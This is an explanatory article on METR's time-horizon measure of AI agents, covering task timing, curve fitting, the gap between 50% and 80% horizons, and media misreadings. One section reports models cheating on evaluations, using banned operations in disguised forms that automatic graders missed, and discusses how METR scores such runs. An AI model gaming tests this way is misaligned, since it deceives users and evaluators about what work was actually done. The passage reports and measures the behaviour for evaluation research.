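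### Whether people can foresee an agent's failures

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can predict a model's failures from how hard a task looks. The models did better on questions that people considered easy. But even the larger models with more training in following instructions got some easy questions wrong, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking. These models also avoided questions less often than earlier ones and more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible, which human checkers frequently missed.

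The models in that study answered single questions and are now several generations old. The Princeton study is more recent and tested agents on GAIA, which has three difficulty levels, from simple lookups to tasks that require several tools. All 15 models had lower success rates on the harder tasks, so human judgments of difficulty still predict average performance.

Task difficulty was less useful for predicting consistency. Rabanser and colleagues found that as tasks got harder, some models became steadily more consistent and others steadily less so. They didn't find the pattern one might expect, in which agents are consistent on easy tasks, where they nearly always succeed, and on very hard ones, where they nearly always fail, but less consistent in between.

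The time a task takes a skilled person is another measure of difficulty, and in the AXRP interview Rein says it explains a decent amount of the variation in models' success. METR also rated how messy its tasks were, and the ratings helped predict success even after accounting for that time. But people disagree about what counts as messy. One of Rein's colleagues would rate none of METR's tasks as messy, partly because a program can score them all.

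Human working time can also be a poor guide to how often models fail outside METR's own tasks. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Higher-paid jobs should generally take engineers longer, so models should fail them more often. The METR researcher who reported this says he still doesn't know why they don't.

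## How METR's 50% time horizon is calculated

Human working time is an imperfect guide to what agents find difficult, but most people have some idea of what a two-hour job is, whereas 60% on one benchmark is hard to compare with 60% on another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed scoring agents by task length, measured in human working time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. People and agents attempt the same tasks, and a curve fitted to the results gives each agent's 50% time horizon.

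### The tasks

The original study used 170 tasks, nearly all of them from three sets:

- 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script.
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take from a minute to about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, and then write a program to do it.
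- 7 machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a set length of eight hours.

METR wrote the single-step tasks to measure old models, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute.

A program scores every run. Some tasks have a continuous score, which Kwa and colleagues convert into success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. A run that gets most of the way to the threshold counts as a failure, the same as a run that achieves nothing.

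In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily exploit a loophole. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

### How long people take

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. On HCAST tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's staff timed themselves on the single-step tasks.

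A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. Completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better than the ordinary average.

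Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length, although only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are likely to have given up. If a task rated at two hours really takes four, an agent that can do it gets credit for only two. But many of the failures had little to do with difficulty, because METR's payments encouraged people to abandon a task and move on to one where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human attempts and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task.

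The contractors' lack of background knowledge has the opposite effect. On a few real faults in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

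### Fitting the curve

METR ran each agent about eight times on each task in the original study and now uses six runs. It then fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. If t is the human time for a task and h50 is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

logit(success) = β(log2 h50 − log2 t)

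The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Because log2 t rises by 1 whenever the length doubles, each doubling lowers the logit by β. A larger β means the predicted success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When t equals h50, the right-hand side is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

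METR uses logistic regression to find the values of h50 and β that best fit the observed successes and failures. It groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Four similar crossword puzzles together therefore count as much as two unrelated tasks.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success level q. Putting q on the left and solving for t gives

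h_q = h50 × 2^(−logit(q) / β)

Suppose an agent attempts tasks of five lengths, with 30 runs at each length.

| Human time | Successes in 30 runs | Success rate | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 | −0.69 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |

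The logit falls by 0.69 each time the task length doubles, so β is 0.69. The logit reaches zero at two hours, which is the agent's 50% horizon. A 90% success rate has a logit of 2.20, so the formula gives a 90% horizon of about 13 minutes.

The result would be the same without the two-hour runs, because the other four lengths give exactly the same curve. A horizon depends on results from the whole range of tasks, and it can fall at a length where METR has no tasks. In this example, the 90% horizon is shorter than any task the agent attempted.

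Kwa and colleagues found that, in real results, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across all models. That is a strong relationship, though one is easier to find when task times range from seconds to many hours. The fit is worse at some task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly got more difficult for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

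Part of the reason may be that much of the time people spend on short tasks has little to do with how difficult the work is. In a sample of recordings of 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeats the whole fit 10,000 times on resampled data. Each time, it draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The interval therefore reflects random variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not errors in the human completion times.

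### Why METR uses 50%

With tasks on both sides of the crossing point, the data determine the curve most precisely near 50%. Horizons at other levels are harder to measure because an error in the slope β also affects them. At 50% the logit is zero, so β drops out of the formula for h_q. If the slope in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.69, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 90% horizon would fall from 13 minutes to 9.5.

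METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would also take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks would affect the result far more than at 50%. If grader errors made 3 of the 228 tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would average only 98.7%.

METR's reasons for using 50% thus have to do with measurement. A user may need a much higher success rate.

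### What the horizon doesn't measure

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are human working time, not the time the agent spends working. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

An agent can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. The agent in the example has a two-hour horizon but fails a third of its runs on one-hour tasks. Success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

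A task's length is the length of a single piece of work that can't easily be divided. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The horizon also applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

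### Estimates from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, from GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to Claude Mythos Preview (added to METR's chart in May 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
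| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | lower limit only |

The first five rows show the values METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a mistake in its calculation that March. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall from 5.3 to 4.3 hours.

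The mistake was in the regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted slope from becoming extreme. A penalty that is too strong makes the curve too flat. For an agent that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. This probably explains why the correction lowered recent estimates.

Changing the tasks can affect the estimate even more. When METR introduced the larger set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs. Estimates for two models are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the test.

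To measure the trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. On the larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old tasks. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the change of tasks.

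The trend is more certain than any single horizon. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for AI models, every model's horizon goes up, but the ratios between the horizons change less. For the same reason, METR may still be able to tell which of two models is better when their intervals in the table overlap.

### Why the highest values are unstable

METR can estimate the 50% point accurately only if the agent fails a substantial share of the longest tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 27 of 30 runs on four-hour tasks and 24 of 30 on eight-hour tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than eight hours. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 26 hours, more than three times the length of the longest task. The table shows how this estimate changes if the agent does slightly better or worse on the eight-hour tasks.

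| Successes on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 22 of 30 | 14 hours |
| 24 of 30 | 26 hours |
| 26 of 30 | more than 400 hours |

Two extra successes raise the estimate more than fifteenfold because they make the curve nearly flat. METR's real estimates use the whole set of tasks, which makes the slope more stable. But when an agent passes almost everything else, the estimates still depend heavily on a few long tasks.

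Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. The confidence interval for its time horizon extends up to 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. David Rein warned on Twitter that METR was serious when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

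When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" should therefore be read as a lower limit, and it doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The scoring rule can make a large difference to estimates at the long end of the range. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

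A model cheats when it passes the grader's test in a way the task doesn't allow. For example, one RE-Bench problem bans certain operations, and models have sometimes used them in a disguised form that the automatic check couldn't detect. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles the scores.

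METR can score a cheated run in three ways, none of them entirely satisfactory. Counting it as a failure makes sense for a user, who didn't get the work they asked for, but the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the run out avoids that problem, but if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't do, the remaining runs will make the model look too capable. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a fault in the test. Counting cheated runs as failures will normally give the lowest horizon, and counting them as successes the highest.

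The highest estimate for Sol is about 24 times the lowest, which equals roughly 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. A headline horizon for a model like this means little without an explanation of how cheating was counted.

### Uncertainty in the human times

An agent's horizon can also be wrong because the human times are wrong. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR bases its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. The sample is small. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for long tasks, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

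The charge of bias is harder to assess. METR's own employees timed the single-step tasks, but those tasks have little influence on the horizons of recent models. Outside contractors did most of the longer tasks. The contractors were mostly graduates of leading universities, so less qualified people might have needed more time. People who already knew the software would have needed much less, as the maintainers' results show.

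An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too. Kwa and colleagues relied on this to argue that their forecast of agents completing long software projects within a decade would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. Similarly, in a November 2026 reanalysis of the uncertainty in the human times, the horizons of individual models changed but the doubling times held.

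An error in the task times that grows with task length would affect the trend. Suppose the times for one-hour tasks are right, but tasks rated at eight hours really take four. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to eight (three doublings) would then really be a rise from one hour to four (two doublings), and the true doubling time would be 50% longer than the measured one. METR can't rule this out by timing more people on short tasks, because many of the long tasks have estimated times.

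### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the time-horizon chart on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it with other evidence on how well public models can do work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks to the tests that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks.

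The longer tasks address the old set's shortage of long tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, well above the old chart's 16-hour limit. The figure is third-hand and has no confidence interval, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

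The same article gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. METR's January estimates were 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for those since 2023. The new figure lies between the two, which suggests that rapid growth has continued but doesn't show that it has sped up.

The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks can keep the 50% point within the test's range, but they are expensive to time, and METR's lengths for the new ones are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Relying more on estimates would make the new horizons more sensitive to errors that grow with task length.

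Models did much worse on the open-ended tests than a reader might expect from the week-long horizon. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, welcomed the new tests and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they have no comparable signal for whether a new evaluation is worth running.

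## Why the 80% time horizon is so much shorter

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed four times out of five. It comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, but for recent models it is roughly five to ten times shorter.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
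| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours | at least 4 to 5 |

The values for Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of tasks and predate the correction of March 2026. The other values come from the larger set. The correction fixed a regularization mistake that, according to METR, had lowered 80% horizons for all models and raised 50% horizons for the strongest ones, so the gap looked wider than it was. Published figures for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon range from 3 hours 6 minutes to 4 hours, the figure the writer Ramez Naam gives in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026).

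METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, a tenfold gap between them is therefore like a delay of about 13 months, or 3.3 doublings. For example, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, close to the 50% horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier.

### A constant risk of failure

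Some gap between the two horizons is unavoidable, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in a 2025 essay, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each minute that the task would take a human.

Under this assumption, success rates decay like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a 24-hour task, because it has to get through two 12-hour stretches in a row. On a six-hour task, its chance is the square root of 0.5, or 71%. In general, the chance of completing a task of length t is

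2^(−t / h50)

where h50 is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to a success rate q and solving for t gives

h_q = h50 × log2(1/q)

For a success rate of q = 0.8, log2(1/q) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99, log2(1/q) is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

An agent with a constant failure rate would therefore have a 50% horizon about three times as long as its 80% horizon. METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 put the ratio at about ten, so their curves are flatter than Ord's model predicts. If Opus 4.6 had a constant failure rate and a 12-hour half-life, it would succeed on 93% of 70-minute tasks, rather than the 80% METR estimates. On very long tasks, METR's curve is higher than Ord's, with a predicted success rate of 40% at 24 hours instead of 25%.

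### What a flatter curve can mean

One explanation is that the risk falls as the work goes on. An agent might misunderstand the instructions in the first few minutes, but if it starts well, it may be able to find and fix most of its later mistakes. METR tried a curve that allows for this, called a Weibull survival curve, in which the chance of success is

2^(−(t / h50)^κ)

Ord's model is the special case in which κ is 1, so doubling a task's length reduces the success rate from 50% to 25%. A tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons needs a κ of about 0.5, which means that a task has to be four times as long to produce the same drop.

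The curve can also be flat because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 32 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. Its overall success rate is then 80% at 42 minutes and 50% at 3.7 hours. The 50% horizon is more than five times the 80% horizon, even though Ord's model holds exactly for each kind of task. The curve is flat because the agent fails some of the short, hard tasks but still completes many of the long, easy ones.

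METR's data contain strong evidence of such differences. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, all of its runs of a task would end the same way about 60% of the time. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. This supports Barnes's claim that models tend to succeed every time or fail every time on METR's tasks, though one set of runs in six still had mixed results.

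An agent with an 80% horizon of 70 minutes may be nearly certain to complete most 70-minute tasks and nearly certain to fail the rest.

### Extrapolating to 95% and 99%

METR's logistic curve gives a horizon for any success rate, and the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 are enough to calculate the others. The curve that fits both implies that the agent's odds of failure halve each time the task becomes 3.2 times shorter. The table compares the calculated horizons with those from Ord's model, using the same 50% horizon for both.

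| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

The 99% horizon differs by a factor of about 30 between the two curves, even though both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Neither figure is a measurement. The tasks of around 20 seconds in METR's set are single-step questions, so we can learn almost nothing about real jobs from a 99% horizon of 20 seconds. At 99.9%, METR's curve gives 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the set.

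The exact shape of the curve also has no theoretical basis. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form". It describes its 50% and 80% horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on which tasks were chosen and who set the human times.

### How long tasks affect the 80% horizon

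Even the 80% horizon is partly an extrapolation. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original study, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. An agent that gets better at hard tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

Suppose a new version of the example agent from the previous section does better on eight-hour tasks and the same on everything else.

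| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 30-minute tasks | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Successes on 1-hour tasks | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Successes on 2-hour tasks | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Successes on 4-hour tasks | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Successes on 8-hour tasks | 6 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 2 hours | about 3.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 30 minutes | about 17 minutes |

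The new version still completes 80% of its runs on 30-minute tasks, but its fitted 80% horizon has dropped to 17 minutes. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it starts falling at shorter task lengths.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. METR recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

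Logistic regression widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons because it heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve predicts a 50% success rate and the run fails, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If it predicts 99.9% and the run fails, the penalty is ln 1,000, or 6.9, ten times as large. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the curve with the smallest total penalty is flatter and predicts a lower success rate on short tasks. This flatter curve has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one.

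A few long tasks also had a large influence on the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. It scored between 86% and 100% on four of the eight-hour research problems in RE-Bench, where Opus 4.5 had scored between 0% and 50%. Those four are among METR's 34 public tasks. When METR left out all 34, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

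### Other curves and errors in task length

Fitting a different curve can narrow the tenfold gap. METR tried eleven alternatives. Some changed the shape of the logistic curve or the penalty for wrong predictions. Others assumed almost nothing about the shape, such as a rolling average. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

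Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If METR rates a four-hour task at one hour, an agent's failures on it lower the success rate for one-hour tasks. Successes on a one-hour task rated at four hours raise the success rate for four-hour tasks.

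Removing these errors would require knowing the true lengths. METR instead estimated their effect by refitting the curve with increasing amounts of artificial error, measuring how the horizons changed, and extending the trend backwards to zero error. The table gives the horizons of Opus 4.6 for four curves, before and after this adjustment. Most of the unadjusted values are approximate because they are calculated from METR's rounded percentage changes.

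| Curve | 50% and 80% horizons | Ratio | Adjusted 50% and 80% horizons | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 and 1.2 hours | 10 | 7.6 and 1.3 hours | 6.0 |
| Logistic, success rate capped at 99.5% | 11.2 and 1.3 hours | 9 | 7.1 and 1.4 hours | 5.0 |
| Logistic, same slope for every model | 8.4 and 1.6 hours | 5 | 7.9 and 1.5 hours | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 11.2 and 1.1 hours | 10 | 6.8 and 1.2 hours | 5.5 |

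After the adjustment, all four curves give a ratio of between five and six. That is about half the original tenfold gap, mostly because the 50% horizon is shorter, but still wider than the threefold gap in Ord's model. But the adjustment is very uncertain. METR can't rule out that errors in task length have no effect on the 50% horizons of leading models, or that correcting them would shorten those horizons by 60%.

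The curve with the same slope for every model deserves more weight than the others because it gave the best predictions when METR tested each method on families of tasks left out of the fit, one at a time. A shared slope gives every model the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so METR's finding suggests that much of the difference between models' ratios is noise. The shared slope also makes a large difference at higher success rates. For Opus 4.6, it implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, six times the figure from METR's usual curve.

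In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian extended the shared-curve approach by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that is the same for all 26 AI models in their analysis. They also fitted a second version based on item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together, as educational testing does with questions and students. Both versions predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures, including those aimed at the 80% horizon.

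Most of the improvement was for models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the gap remains for the latest models under the new method. But the method also shows that tasks hardly get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes 80% horizons in that range very sensitive to small changes in success rate. Suppose an agent's success rate falls only from 81% on two-minute tasks to 79% on 30-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is somewhere between those lengths, but a gain of just over one percentage point would move it past 30 minutes, and an equally small loss would move it below two. One model could therefore appear to have an 80% horizon several times longer than another's when their success rates are nearly the same.

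### Comparing agents with people

People fail at tasks too, so a fixed threshold of 80% or 99% may hold agents to a standard that people doing the same tasks wouldn't meet. METR's method makes this easy to overlook, because failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length.

METR's human contractors had a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours. For tasks of that length, the curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of 78%, though the curve comes from the later set of tasks. The contractors' 50% is probably too low an estimate of how often a competent person would succeed, because METR's payments encouraged them to give up on difficult tasks, while an employee who has to finish a job can keep working or ask a colleague.

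The argument is more convincing for very high thresholds. METR cites human reliability research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Someone who fails 1% of trivial tasks would have no 99.5% horizon, however skilled they were at long projects. If an agent had a 99% horizon of a few seconds, that would be a poor reason to prefer a person who makes slips as often as the agent does.

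Slips at that rate can't account for a failure rate of 20%, though. The capped curve in the table above tests this by assuming that an agent fails at least one run in 200, however easy the task. Before the adjustment for errors in task length, the cap raises the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 only from about 70 minutes to 77, so most of the gap must come from something else. To find out whether people would do better on the same 70-minute tasks, METR would have to pay them to keep working until they succeeded or ran out of ideas.

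### 80% horizons on companies' own research

AI companies have begun publishing results on the work their own researchers give to agents, which is less tidy than METR's tasks. The 80% horizon on that work appears to be minutes rather than hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas nobody intervenes in METR's tests.

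The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success rate in March | Success rate in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below 80%, so the 80% horizon must be well under two hours. A logistic curve through the two October rates, using each range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, reaches 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved, but this may be the effect Kwa described, because the calculation uses only long tasks and improvement on those flattens the curve. Success rates on short tasks would be needed to show whether agents had also become more dependable on them.

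The type of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single 80% horizon for all research work would therefore be too short for monitoring and too long for writing that code. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

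Naam gives 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the OpenAI figure, Naam raised the value OpenAI reports to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjusted figure matches the rough calculation above, but the two methods are different and the agreement doesn't confirm either.

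Naam then compares these figures with the 80% horizons he would expect on METR's tasks, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The expected horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and rely on a rule of thumb that an 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the rule overestimated a horizon by the equivalent of five points, the ratio of 33 would fall to about 17.

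The two kinds of horizon also measure human time differently. METR's task lengths come mostly from contractors who were new to the code, while Naam treats the companies' figures as the time an expert in the work would need. He mentions an estimate that the two groups' times differ by up to tenfold, and argues that this is too little to explain his ratios. The difference could still explain a large part of them. On a few faults in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those rates, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours.

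## How the press, users and forecasters read the numbers

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes for an 80% success rate. METR's page shows both figures and explains them, but a headline or post usually has room for only one, and the writer has to decide how much of the explanation to keep.

### From the paper to the headline

Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, and by that spring people were complaining about how it was being read. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, accept that the paper makes no claim about tasks in general but object that social media posts did. None of the tweets they saw mentioned that a result about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, on the blog Second Thoughts, says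 many people took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. It argues that the study offers little evidence about this and, if anything, counts against the most aggressive forecasts.

Some writers included the success rate and the kind of task when they reported time horizons. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the length of software and research tasks the best systems could complete "with 50% reliability" had grown since January from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

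METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart that December, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, is fairly careful. Readers can see from "some" that the model can't do every such task, although they could take "lasting" to mean that the model itself works for five hours. The article gives the 50% success rate and adds that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

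The same article also makes a new mistake by giving the size of METR's test as 14 samples, when it had about 170 tasks. The article links to Shashwat Goel's critique, *How to game the METR plot*, which includes the line "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". The Decoder probably applied a figure for part of the test to the whole.

*This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026), published in MIT Technology Review on February 5, 2026, discusses such misunderstandings. A news aggregator then ran an AI-written summary of the article. The summary opens by calling METR "MITs nonprofit research group", but METR is an independent organization in Berkeley. The error seems to come from confusing METR with the magazine's owner. The summary includes the wide range for Opus 4.5, from two to 20 hours, but its opening sentence gives the five-hour figure without a success rate.

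In an April 2026 article on Claude Opus 4.6, Lee lists models by the length of task they "could complete" or were "able to finish", ending with 12 hours for Opus 4.6. He gives no success rate in the list. He then explains at length how uncertain the 12-hour figure is, and warns that the apparent acceleration in AI progress might be "just a statistical artifact". His readers will know that the true figure could be five hours or 66, but they may still think that Opus 4.6 normally finishes 12-hour tasks.

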